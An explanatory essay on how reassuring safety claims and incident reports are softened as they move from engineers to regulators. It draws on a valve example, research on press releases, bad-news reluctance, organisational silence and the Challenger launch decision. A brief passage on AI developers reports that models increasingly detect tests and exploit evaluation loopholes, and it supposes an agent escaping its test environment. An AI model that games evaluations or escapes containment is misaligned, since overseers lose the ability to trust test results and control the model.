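# How reassuring safety claims and incident reports change on their way to regulators

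## What happens to a safety claim between the engineers and the regulator?

A safety claim is a statement that a system's risk is low, known or controlled. Manufacturers make such claims about aircraft and medicines, operators about power stations, and now AI developers about their models. The regulator who has to act on a claim has seldom watched the tests behind it. Engineers run the tests and write them up, managers condense the write-up, lawyers and press officers edit it, and an official at the agency condenses it again for a superior. By then, the claim is often more reassuring than the one the engineers wrote.

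In an invented example, a company makes a valve that must shut off a gas line when the pressure rises. An engineer tests it 40 times on a rig, and it closes every time. She has no cold chamber or backup battery available, so she cannot test it below freezing or on backup power. Her team reports "no failure in 40 runs, two conditions untested". The second half of that line is a caveat, a stated limit or doubt attached to a safety claim. Weeks later, the regulator reads a version without the caveat, "testing found no failures".

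Forty runs without a failure are also weaker evidence than they sound. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded surgeons that when a complication has not occurred in n trials, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. For the valve, that gives 3/40, or 7.5%. If the valve fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of forty runs without a failure is (1 − p)^40, which drops to 5% when p is a little over 7%. A valve that fails one time in twenty would still pass all forty runs about 13% of the time. The limit also applies only to the conditions the engineer tested, so there is no figure for frost or backup power. The regulator can't work out any of this from "testing found no failures", because that phrase leaves out both the number of runs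 and the caveat.

### The stages

The wording might change like this on its way.

| Stage | Writer | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Test engineer | Log of 40 closings, all successful; no cold run, no backup-power run |
| Team report | Head of the test team | No failure in 40 runs, two conditions untested |
| Management summary | Programme manager | No failures in 40 runs; remaining tests scheduled |
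| Legal and press review | Lawyer, press officer | No failures in testing to date |
| Filing | Regulatory affairs office | Testing found no failures |
| Agency's own briefing | Case officer | Manufacturer's testing found no failures; no concerns |
| Public statement | Agency or company | The valve has passed its safety tests |

Every line down to the filing is true. The manager keeps part of the caveat, though "remaining tests scheduled" presents a gap in the evidence as a matter of scheduling. Only the last two lines go beyond what the engineer found, and the people who wrote them had never seen the figure 40. The overall change is still a distortion, even though nobody had to lie. A distortion is a change in a claim or report, as people pass it on, that the evidence available at the time did not justify, and nobody learned anything between the log and the filing that showed the valve was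 safer in frost.

Researchers have measured the press stage more closely than the others, though in health science rather than engineering. In *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues compared the 462 press releases on health-related studies that twenty leading British universities issued in 2011 with the journal papers and the resulting news stories. They graded the wording by strength, so a statement that wine "is associated with" cancer ranks below one that it "might increase" the risk, which ranks below a flat statement that it increases the risk. Of the releases they could compare on each point, 40% gave more direct advice than the paper, 33% made a stronger causal claim, and 36% extrapolated further from animals or cells to people. Most of the exaggeration was present before journalists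 wrote their stories. When a release overstated a cause, 81% of the resulting news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not.

A second study, *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016), added 534 press releases from leading journals and found a caveat in only about 15% of those where one would have been relevant. When a release included a caveat, the odds that the news included one were more than nine times higher, and newspapers covered the story no less often. The data are correlational, so they cannot prove that adding a caveat to a release leads journalists to include it, but they are evidence against the common assumption that caveats prevent coverage or that journalists cut them anyway. Neither study examined submissions to regulators, and a manufacturer that wants a licence has different motives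 from a university that wants coverage. Other fields can mostly learn from the method of comparing each text with the one before it and looking for changes early in the chain.

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) describes how lawyers affect what is reported after a cyberattack, based on 69 interviews conducted between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. A company under attack often lets outside lawyers hire the technical investigators, because American courts may then keep the findings confidential. All 23 lawyers in the study said they do not always encourage a final written report, and about half said their standard practice is to tell the investigators not to write one. When there is a report, the lawyers help draft it. One former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who did not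 want him to write that a particular server was vulnerable. One law firm never released documents to a regulator and offered to answer questions orally instead. Insurers, whom the lawyers brief by telephone, complained that the account they received was often garbled.

Some of the lawyers' reasons are good. They told the researchers that security firms write alarming assessments to sell more work, and that they paste in recommendations that do not fit the client. If that is right, a lawyer who strikes out a dramatic warning may make the text more accurate. But someone who has only the edited version cannot tell whether the lawyer removed a sales pitch or a finding. Schwarcz and colleagues concede that interviews cannot establish how common any of these practices is.

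### Kinds of change

The valve's filing lost a caveat. A claim can become more reassuring in other ways, some of them harder to see.

A writer can round a number in a way that makes a result look safer. If the slowest closing took 2.4 seconds and the limit is 2.5 seconds, a summary that gives "about two seconds" makes the margin look five times as large as it was.

The name for an event can also become milder. Suppose that the valve jammed for four seconds on one run and then closed. The event is a "jam" in the log, a "slow closure" in the team report, and a "transient" in the filing. All three terms fit, but "jam" is the one that would probably prompt an official to call.

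The company can also define "failure" narrowly enough to exclude the event. If "failure" means that the valve never closes, the jam doesn't count, and "no failure in 40 runs" is true by definition. This is hard to detect because the sentence in the filing stays the same while the meaning of "failure" changes, and the definition may be in an annex that nobody at the agency opens.

Delay can make a claim misleading even when its definitions stay the same. The engineers run the cold test in April and the valve sticks, but the company doesn't tell the agency until July, after receiving its licence. Every document may be accurate when it is signed, yet for three months the agency relies on a claim the company knows is out of date.

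None of these changes is improper in itself. A summary has to leave out some caveats and decimal places, and a company has to define failure somehow. A reader who knows only that a claim has changed can therefore conclude very little about whether the change was proper.

### Three causes and a test with dates in it

The caveat may be missing from the filing because it was no longer true. The engineer may have borrowed a cold chamber and a battery, run both remaining conditions, and seen the valve close every time. Removing the caveat would then be an honest correction based on new information, and keeping it would have misled the agency into thinking the valve was less tested than it was.

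Perhaps, though, the manager had one line on a slide for the valve, among thirty other components, and left out the clause about untested conditions because it did not fit. The lawyer and the regulatory affairs office never saw it. This is loss in summarising, and it can happen without bad faith. Psychologists and organisation theorists have studied why such losses tend to make claims more reassuring.

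The third possibility is withholding, which means leaving out something the speaker knew and the recipient needed. In this case, the manager knew about the two conditions, knew that the agency's form asked for the tested range, and cut the clause. Withholding is not always easy to distinguish from innocent loss. A manager who remembers the caveat but sincerely thinks it trivial still leaves it out knowingly. Whether the regulator needed it depends on what the law required, what the agency had asked, and whether the caveat could have changed the agency's decision.

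All three histories produce the same four words in the filing. Telling them apart requires knowing who knew what, on what date, and what the next document contained. Suppose the team report is dated 10 March and the filing 2 April. If the valve passed both missing tests on 20 March, the shorter sentence is an honest update. If it failed the cold test on 20 March, the engineer emailed the manager about it on 21 March, and the manager then approved the filing, the manager was withholding the result. If it failed on 5 April, the failure doesn't count against the filing, and what matters is what the next document contained and when the company sent it. If nobody ran the missing tests, the caveat still held on 2 April and dropping it was a distortion, whose cause depends on what the person who cut it had read.

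The same question applies to a revision, meaning any later change to a published account. A company that reports two faulty valves in May and forty in August may have counted honestly both times, or it may already have recorded forty internally in May.

People's later recollections are poor evidence of what happened to a safety claim between the engineers and the regulator. In *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) examined four major accidents for signs of misplaced confidence beforehand. They warn that testimony about earlier beliefs mainly reflects what the witness thinks after the accident, whether the witness now claims that the danger was obvious or that nobody could have seen it. They prefer to infer beliefs from what people did, but add that actions alone cannot distinguish someone who behaved sensibly on a false belief from someone who behaved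 badly on a true one. They therefore assume that people acted reasonably. That assumption works for a study of beliefs, but it can't be used to determine whether information was lost or withheld, because it presupposes the answer. Telling the two apart requires something written at the time, such as a log, a draft with its edits, or an email with its list of recipients.

The test also can't detect errors in the first document, because it uses that document as its baseline. Sumner and colleagues used the journal paper in the same way, while granting that papers exaggerate as well. If the engineers' report is overconfident, everyone after them can copy it faithfully and the regulator will still be misinformed. Rae and Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for this fault at the source, where a safety activity gives people confidence out of proportion to what it tells them about real problems.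 Testing a warm valve forty times on a clean rig could be such an activity.

### Why the best evidence comes from failures

Companies rarely publish their internal logs, drafts and emails. Inquiries and courts can compel people to hand these over and testify about them, so most detailed knowledge of filtered safety claims comes from accident investigations and lawsuits. Even then, the evidence may be incomplete, because a court cannot order a company to produce a report that its lawyers told the investigators not to write.

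Accident inquiries examine only systems that failed. Suppose that inquiries into ten accidents find a dropped caveat in nine of the files. This would point to dropped caveats as a cause of accidents only if caveats survive more often in the files of systems that never failed, which inquiries don't examine. Managers everywhere may drop caveats at about the same rate, and most of them may be lucky. Rae and Alexander's study has this limitation because they picked four major accidents in which beliefs about safety were already a significant part of the story. Accident files can show how and where a claim changed and who knew about it, but not how often such changes happen.

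An archive of public inquiries makes companies look worse than they are, but an archive of private, voluntary reports would make them look better. Investigators told Schwarcz and colleagues that a favourable investigation was more likely to end in a written report, and several lawyers said they would be unlikely to ask for a report if the client's security had been extremely poor.

The press-release studies avoid both problems because the researchers included a whole year's releases, whether or not any harm followed. This was possible because the papers, releases and news stories were all public, whereas in most industries only the last documents in the chain are public.

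### The same chain at an AI developer

For AI developers, the equivalent of the forty runs is an evaluation, a test of what an AI model can or will do. In red teaming, one kind of evaluation, people deliberately look for weaknesses in a model and for ways to misuse it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Even with every caveat in place, "testing found no failures" is therefore weaker evidence about such a model than about a valve, which behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it.

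An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a terminal (a window for typing commands). Definitions differ on how much people stay involved. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes agents as working with relatively little human intervention, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) refers to little or no human oversight. An engineer who watches an agent for an hour without intervening is still overseeing it, so the choice of word matters when a company describes what its agent did and who was in charge.

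The World Internet Conference defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to consequences such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or loss of property. Read literally, this definition would allow a company to truthfully report no incidents even if an agent had escaped its test environment, as long as staff stopped it before it did any damage.

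A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, published when the model is released. Regulators and the public read the same text, so it serves as both the filing and the public statement. A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025.

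A framework may also contain rules about what the company will disclose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. For major deployments, the company commits to publishing the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations and its reasons for releasing the model. It may redact or summarise the results and safeguards where necessary, for example to protect intellectual property or safety. Employees may also request a summary of the test results, with limits on highly sensitive information. Both these employees and a regulator reading the system card may therefore start from a summary.

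## Why do reports grow more reassuring as they move up an organisation?

In the valve example, a manager who had one line on a slide left out the clause about untested conditions. Lack of space explains why the manager had to cut something, but not why they cut the caveat and kept "no failures". Psychologists, economists and sociologists have proposed several explanations since the 1950s. According to some, people soften bad news when they expect to suffer for delivering it. According to others, caveats can disappear even when nobody is afraid, because of how organisations divide up work and summarise documents. A company that protects people who report bad news may therefore remove the fear and still leave the caveat in an annex.

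### Reluctance to deliver bad news

Psychologists call people's reluctance to pass on bad news the mum effect. *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes a 1970 experiment in which Rosen and Tesser tested the effect with 36 participants. While each participant worked on a dummy task, a second experimenter came in and announced that another participant, who was not there, should call home for either good news or bad. Both experimenters then left, supposedly to look for the missing person, and soon afterwards an accomplice playing that person walked in.

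All but one of the 36 participants told the accomplice that there was a message. When the news was good, 82% also said it was good, but only 26% of those with bad news said it was bad, even after the accomplice asked whether they knew anything else about the call. Most people with bad news passed on only the harmless part, as the valve manager did with "remaining tests scheduled".

The participants had not caused the bad news and had no career at stake, which suggests that the effect does not depend on having a boss. It seems to depend on who is listening. In a follow-up by Tesser, Rosen and Conlee in 1972, a participant sat in a waiting room with two accomplices, one of whom was expecting a call with news. When that accomplice came back after the call, every participant passed on good news, but only half passed on bad news. When the other accomplice came back instead, 85% said that the call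 had come and whether the news was good or bad. If engineers behave in the same way, their colleagues may know about a failed test while the manager whose schedule depends on it has heard nothing.

Other researchers have repeated the finding, though not under all conditions. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) describes an experiment in which researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Finders returned more of the cards with favourable messages, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. The finders never met the recipients, so embarrassment in front of them cannot explain this result.

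In 1975, Tesser and Rosen listed possible motives for being reluctant to pass on bad news, including guilt, fear that the recipient will think badly of the messenger, and not wanting to spoil the recipient's mood. *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013), an experiment with 165 pairs of women, found this reluctance equally among friends and strangers. Its data fitted concern about the messenger's own image better than concern for the recipient's feelings. If the same is true in companies, telling engineers that the boss can take bad news will do less to encourage reporting than assuring them that reporting it won't count against them.

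Instructions may also weaken the effect. Head and colleagues had 35 students play middle managers who had to tell their subordinates whether the company had approved budget requests. When the answer was no, the managers chose face-to-face meetings significantly more often than the telephone or a memo, although the researchers had expected them to prefer memos. The students' task was to pass the news on, so the experiment did not test whether people would withhold it, and the news only went downwards. An earlier study by Fisher, which they cite, found that superiors gave performance feedback faster when a subordinate had done badly than when the subordinate had done well. People may therefore pass bad news down a hierarchy more readily than up it.

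### What a summary leaves behind

People often draw a conclusion from a body of evidence and then pass on the conclusion without the evidence or their doubts. March and Simon (1993), in *Organizations*, first published in 1958, called this uncertainty absorption, and it happens even when everyone is candid. For example, an engineer has a log of forty runs, the manager has a sentence about the log, and the manager's superior has a green cell in a spreadsheet. Someone who receives only the conclusion can't check it and has to decide how far to trust the sender. Whoever writes the first summary therefore has much of the power over what the organisation believes, and that person may be quite junior.

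Large organisations cannot do without uncertainty absorption. A programme manager with thirty components cannot read thirty logs, and organisations employ test engineers so that others need not repeat their work. The process makes claims more definite, whether the news is good or bad. If an engineer concluded on thin evidence that the valve was dangerous, her doubts could be lost just as easily, and the board would hear an unqualified warning. Reports become more reassuring in this way when the provisional conclusion was already reassuring, as it usually will be in a programme where most tests end in a pass.

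The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a related pattern in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his history of nuclear missile guidance. The people who built the guidance systems had a fair amount of doubt about the missiles' accuracy, because they knew what could go wrong. People committed to a rival, such as the manned bomber, had a great deal. Doubt was lowest in between, among those who belonged to the missile programme or relied on its products without producing the figures themselves. MacKenzie called this dip the certainty trough. The manager who presents the valve to the agency is probably in it, since he or she believes in the project but is too far from the rig to remember the missing cold chamber.

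His curve sketches a pattern and isn't based on measurements of doubt. It also rests on the assumption that the people closest to the work judge it best, which isn't always true. Rae and Alexander's "probative blindness" begins with the people who run the safety activity, and an engineer who has spent years on a valve may trust it more than an outsider would.

### Careers and silence

Economists added self-interest to the explanation. Gordon Tullock, a former American diplomat, argued in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965) that an official who wants promotion depends on a superior's good opinion and chooses what to report accordingly. Anthony Downs built on this in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). He argued that every official tends to exaggerate information that reflects well on them and play down what reflects badly, and that these distortions accumulate because each level works from what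 the level below selected.

Downs also thought that superiors would guard against distorted reports. They can discount what they hear, because they once wrote such reports themselves. They can also give two units overlapping tasks and compare the answers, bypass the intermediate levels and ask the engineer directly, or require a fixed form that leaves little freedom in wording. The valve agency's form, which has a box for the tested range, is an example of the last method, but it works only if somebody notices when the box is empty.

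In *Organizational Silence* (2000), Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken tried to explain why employees of the same company so often know about a problem and all say nothing, rather than why one individual stays silent. In their theory, managers may fear negative feedback and believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers centralise decisions and set up few ways of reporting upwards. Employees compare experiences and come to share the view that speaking up is pointless or dangerous, even if they have never tried it. The article has no data of its own, but its theory explains why publicly punishing one person could silence employees who never met them.

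Executives receive regular status reports on whether a software project is on time, within budget and working. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, summarises a 2007 study by Snow, Keil and Wallace of 56 experienced project managers. According to the article, the managers wrote biased reports 60% of the time, and the bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. This implies that roughly 40% or more of the reports were too optimistic, and 20% or less were too pessimistic.

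The figures are less certain than they look. In *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting*, Keil, Smith and colleagues (2014) explain that the work behind the figures grew out of a simulation model, which was based on the opinions of a few risk experts as well as the sample of 56 managers. They add that the result concerns high-risk projects and that nobody knows exactly how often misreporting happens. The article for executives leaves out two of these caveats, the model and the restriction to high-risk projects, and says only that the researchers "reviewed the records" of the managers.

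A superior who uses Downs's first defence and discounts every report will misjudge the 40% that were accurate and be even further off on the 20% that were already too pessimistic. This gives an honest engineer a reason to start exaggerating the good news, because her superior will read an accurate report as worse than she meant it.

In other studies that MIT Sloan Management Review describes, project managers reported less accurately when the executive above them had more power over their careers, and said they would be less candid about a project that a senior manager had repeatedly championed. One interviewee called reporting the truth about such a project "career suicide". Another wrote many critical reports until the company thanked him or her over lunch and ended the job. Employees were also less likely to report a problem when they thought they were responsible for it or still had time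 to fix it. An engineer who expects to fix a sticking valve within days may see no reason to report it, but if the repair takes months, the delay can mislead a regulator.

Even when bad news isn't hidden, executives may ignore it. In case studies of failed projects, some participants had tried to warn people with the power to stop the projects, but their efforts had no effect. Many auditors told the researchers that executives played down or disregarded their findings. In an experiment with 60 students, the messenger's credibility affected whether readers thought a negative report was relevant. A warning can therefore reach executives intact and still be missing from what they send out.

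### Structural secrecy

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle that broke up in 1986, Diane Vaughan argued that division of labour and reporting rules can hide information without anyone intending it. She called this structural secrecy. Each unit sees its own part of the evidence and writes in its own technical language. Rules on what is reportable determine what moves up. Senior people receive so much paper that they read summaries, and outside overseers depend on the organisation for most of what they know. In the valve company, the test team might record the missing cold run in a database that the regulatory affairs office can't log in to, so the filing could be wrong even though both offices had followed their procedures.

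Vaughan's other concept, the normalization of deviance, concerns the standard engineers use to judge a result. Suppose that the specification allows no sticking, and a valve sticks for one second. The engineers investigate, calculate that the gas line can tolerate three seconds, and record the event as an acceptable risk. At the next test the valve sticks for two seconds. This is within the new limit, so it needs less explanation than the first event, and the summary may not mention it. Each step has a supporting analysis and a signature. An investigator will find no email ordering anyone to conceal the sticking valve, because the engineers believed what they wrote.

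This makes the dated test from the valve example harder to apply. The records may show that the engineers knew about each event but sincerely no longer regarded it as a problem. In that case, the useful evidence is the sequence of limits, with the date and reason for each change. Changing the limit to three seconds was a correction if new tests justified it, but not if the main argument was that nothing had gone wrong so far. Vaughan derived her concepts from a single disaster, which does not show how often drifting standards do harm.

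### How long a caveat lasts

Small losses at each layer can add up to a large one. Suppose that four layers stand between the engineer and the regulator, and that each keeps a given caveat with probability 0.8. The caveat reaches the regulator only if all four keep it, which has a probability of 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, so the regulator would miss it more often than not. For the caveat to arrive nine times in ten, each layer would have to keep it with a probability of about 0.974.

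The model assumes that the layers act independently, that a lost caveat is never restored, and that the regulator has no other source. If the engineer can also contact the regulator directly, and this channel delivers the caveat with probability d whatever happens in the hierarchy, the regulator misses the caveat only if both routes fail. It therefore receives the caveat with probability 1 − (1 − 0.41)(1 − d).

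| Route to the regulator | Chance that the caveat arrives |
|---|---|
| Four layers, each keeping it with probability 0.8 | 0.41 |
| Two separate chains of four such layers | 0.65 |
| Four layers and a direct channel that works half the time | 0.70 |
| Four layers and a direct channel that works four times in five | 0.88 |

A direct channel that works only half the time does more good than a complete second hierarchy, because a second hierarchy adds layers where the caveat can be dropped.

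The weakest assumption is that the layers act independently. Morrison and Milliken's climate of silence affects every layer at once, and probably the direct channel as well. Suppose half of all companies are candid and always keep the caveat, while in the other half each layer keeps it with probability 0.6. The average probability per layer is still 0.8. The caveat always arrives in the candid companies, but in the silent ones it arrives with probability 0.6⁴, or about 13% of the time. The average across all companies is 56%, which is better than 41%, but a regulator dealing with a silent company still has only a 13% chance of receiving the caveat. The direct channel helps most in silent companies, even though it is least reliable there. If it works with probability 0.6, it raises the chance from 13% to 65%.

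A second channel, such as an audit, can also change how the layers behave. Keil and colleagues studied nine computing projects in one American state, where an oversight board audited large projects and could cut off their funding by withdrawing certification. In 118 interviews with 95 people, they found that some project teams considered the auditors' scrutiny unfair and useless, and became defensive in their reports. The auditors took this for deception or incompetence and scrutinised the teams more closely, which made them even more defensive. The board sponsored the research, and the pattern appeared in only some of the projects, so the study is evidence that auditing can backfire but does not estimate how often it does.

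In the model, such a backlash could cancel the benefit. Suppose that auditors find the missing caveat one time in five, but their presence makes each layer more guarded, which lowers its probability of keeping the caveat from 0.8 to 0.7. The caveat then gets through the hierarchy 24% of the time and through at least one of the two routes 39% of the time, slightly less than the 41% without auditors. If the auditors found it half the time, the figure would be 62%, and the audit would be worth having despite the resentment.

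Losing caveats makes a report more reassuring only if reassuring statements disappear more slowly. If both disappear at the same rate, the report gets shorter but keeps its balance. If a reassuring conclusion has a 0.95 chance of surviving each layer, it survives four layers 81% of the time, about twice as often as the caveat in the calculation. Among members of the public, however, researchers have found that reassuring statements disappear faster than caveats.

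### When retelling makes a risk sound worse

*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) studied how information about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, passed along 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles with differing views on its use and side effects, then discussed triclosan with a second person who had not read them. The second talked to a third, and so on, with no time limit and no instructions about what to say. The researchers recorded and transcribed the conversations, tracked 61 pieces of information down the chains, and counted the sentences that presented triclosan as safe or as dangerous.

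Most of the information was lost along the way. In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information, of which 13 reached the next conversation and three reached the end, all distorted. Losses were heavier at the first two positions, after which each remaining piece had about a 0.2 chance of being lost at the next handover. The corresponding 0.8 chance of being passed on happens to match the figure in the calculation above, but conversations about a chemical are a poor guide to how managers edit reports.

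Reassuring statements disappeared faster than alarming ones. On the researchers' fitted curves, the tenth speaker made about 11% as many reassuring statements as the first and about 24% as many alarming ones. The messages became shorter, less accurate and more worrying, the reverse of what happened with the valve.

Most participants made the message more alarming, but some made it more reassuring, and those who considered triclosan riskier tended to pass on a more alarming version. This correlation was weak (0.25), and the researchers measured participants' opinions after the conversation, when the message could already have influenced them. Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020), in *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, avoided this problem by asking people about triclosan before they read anything. In their single-step version of the experiment, people who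 were more concerned beforehand also wrote more negative messages (correlation 0.29).

Moussaïd and colleagues also simulated longer chains. Each simulated person starts with a level of concern between 0 and 1, hears a message, and moves about 45% of the way towards it, a figure estimated from the experiment. If someone with a low initial concern of 0.2 receives a message in which 80% of the statements are alarming, their concern rises by 0.45 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 0.27, to 0.47. They are still slightly on the reassured side, so they tend to pass on a slightly milder message to the next person, who also starts at 0.2. In a long chain of like-minded people, the message ends up expressing the group's original view, even if it began by contradicting it. A chain of confident managers could therefore turn a warning into a reassurance as readily as a chain of anxious citizens does the opposite.

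The topic may matter too. In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) had 154 people pass written messages along 14 chains. Half the chains began with balanced articles about nuclear energy and half with balanced articles about food additives. The nuclear messages became significantly more negative along the chain, while the trend for food additives was not significant. But the two trends did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment does not show that messages about frightening topics become negative faster. People who knew more about the subject beforehand passed on less negative messages.

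In one branch of each chain, the sixth person received the original articles along with the latest message, much as a regulator might receive the test log as well as the summary. This reduced factual distortion from 61% of statements to 20%, but did not significantly reduce the share of negative statements. The direct channel in the earlier calculation may therefore restore missing facts more easily than balance if the reader has already absorbed someone else's slant.

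Popovic and colleagues found that the sender's physical state can also affect how reassuring a message is. Before the task, half of their participants had to speak in public and do mental arithmetic in front of an audience. This group became less worried by the articles than the control group, and fewer of the statements in their messages were negative (37%, compared with 43%). However, people who reported feeling more stressed were more concerned and wrote more alarming messages. The stress in this experiment had nothing to do with the risk, so the findings may not apply to engineers before a launch deadline. The researchers also called their analysis of the messages exploratory.

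The people in these chains had not made the triclosan, had no superior who wanted to sell it, and stood to lose nothing by calling it dangerous. In the mum experiments and the status reports, the bad news affected the listener or reflected on the speaker. The comparison is indirect, because no experiment described here passed a risk message up a real hierarchy. But the results are compatible if retelling mainly removes detail and people's incentives and prior beliefs determine which details they leave out.

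On that reading, some organisations should produce reports that grow more alarming. The lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed accused security firms of this, because a frightening assessment sells further work. A safety department asking for a larger budget has a similar motive. A company waiting for a licence to sell its valve has an incentive to make its reports more reassuring, and everyone there who has watched the valve close forty times has also been reassured by experience.

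## What did managers and regulators hear before Challenger, Columbia and the 737 MAX crashes?

Investigators of the three disasters obtained charts, messages and meeting records from before the accidents, which can help show who knew what, and when. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke up while returning from orbit on 1 February 2003. Each had a crew of seven. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*). NASA both operated the shuttles and decided whether they were safe to fly, so engineers' doubts had to reach its own senior managers, whereas Boeing had to satisfy an outside regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

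### Two estimates of the same risk

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate the Challenger accident. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the very low ones. He pointed out that if management was right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

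Feynman began his case against the low figure with the record of earlier rockets. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature rockets, leaving out the first flights of new designs. Careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the figure below 1 in 100, but 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. Each shuttle also had two solid-fuel boosters, which doubled the risk. NASA officials answered that the shuttle carried people, so the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. He also noted that the officials cited NASA's own history of successes but would not accept the failures of earlier rockets as evidence.

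Feynman argued that a system that fails once in 100,000 flights should have a long run of uneventful ones. On several shuttle flights, however, hot gas had eroded or blown past the O-rings, the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints. On one flight the erosion went a third of a radius into the ring. Officials spoke of "a safety factor of three" because, in an experiment, a ring had failed only when the cut was a full radius deep. Feynman compared this to a bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The beam was not designed to crack, so the crack means that the design has failed, and the remaining two thirds are not a safety margin. He added that nobody understood why the erosion varied from flight to flight, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next flight.

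The shuttle's own record could not have supported management's figure of 1 in 100,000 either. Before Challenger, it had flown 24 times without losing a crew, which gives an upper 95% confidence limit of about 12% per flight (1 − 0.05^(1/24)). NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to bring that limit down to 1 in 100,000. The accident was strong evidence against management's figure. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was about 22% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, but only about 1 in 4,000 if the risk was 1 in 100,000.

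For the shuttle's main engines, engineers disagreed with each other as well as with managers. Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, estimated the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center said 1 in 300, the managers above them said 1 in 100,000, and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. This roughly fits MacKenzie's certainty trough, with managers the least doubtful and the outsider the most. But the Rocketdyne engineers, whose company built the engines, gave an estimate less than one-thirtieth of the Marshall engineers' figure.

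Feynman also found that the definition of failure had changed. The FAA counts a cracked turbine blade as a failure. After cracks appeared in the blades of a fuel pump, the shuttle programme counted only a blade that broke completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. The programme let the blades run for up to 1,375 seconds at full power, although inspectors had already found a crack at that running time. Feynman granted that the cracks might grow slowly enough to be harmless. The three main engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, so this is a rare case of an investigator finding loosened standards in a part that had not caused the accident.

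Feynman saw no sign that standards for the shuttle's flight software had gradually weakened, as he found they had for the boosters and engines. A separate group tested the software as a sceptical customer would, and treated every error it found as serious. Managers had, however, recently proposed cutting back the tests to save money.

Feynman offered two explanations for management's figure. Managers may have wanted to assure the government of success so that it would keep paying, or they may have believed the figure because they barely communicated with their own engineers. The first would be deliberate distortion, and the second would mean that the engineers' estimate was lost on its way up. Feynman did not claim to know which was true. NASA later accepted the engineers' figure. Edward Tufte, a Yale specialist in presenting information who reviewed shuttle risk material for NASA, described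 the official number in 2006 as "a cloudy 1 in 100" in *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science*. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The chance of losing two or more is about 39% at the engineers' figure of 1 in 100, and about one in a million at management's figure of 1 in 100,000.

### The night before Challenger's launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, engineers in Utah at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, learned that the temperature at the launch site would fall far below freezing. Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) the next morning. The coldest previous launch had an O-ring temperature of 53°F (12°C), and that flight also had the worst leakage of hot gas past a seal. The Commission reconstructed who heard about the engineers' concern.

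| Time | Recipient | What the recipient heard |
|---|---|---|
| 5.45 pm | Managers at Marshall, which supervised the boosters | Cold may affect the seals; one manager heard a recommendation to delay, another only questions |
| 8.45 pm | Marshall managers and engineers | Thiokol recommends not launching below 53°F |
| About 11 pm | The same people | Temperature is a concern but the data are inconclusive; Thiokol recommends launching |
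| About 11.30 pm | Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager | High seas may delay recovery of the boosters; nothing about the O-rings |
| 5 am | William Lucas, the director of Marshall | Thiokol had a concern about the cold, since resolved |
| 9 am | NASA's top launch managers | Ice on the launch pad; apparently nothing about the O-rings |

Thiokol first recommended against launching, then reversed its position during a break in the second teleconference. Robert Lund, its vice president of engineering, had presented the recommendation. Larry Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, challenged it, and a senior Marshall engineer said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol then went off the line for about half an hour. Two of its engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening.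 A senior vice president told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers decided to reverse the recommendation.

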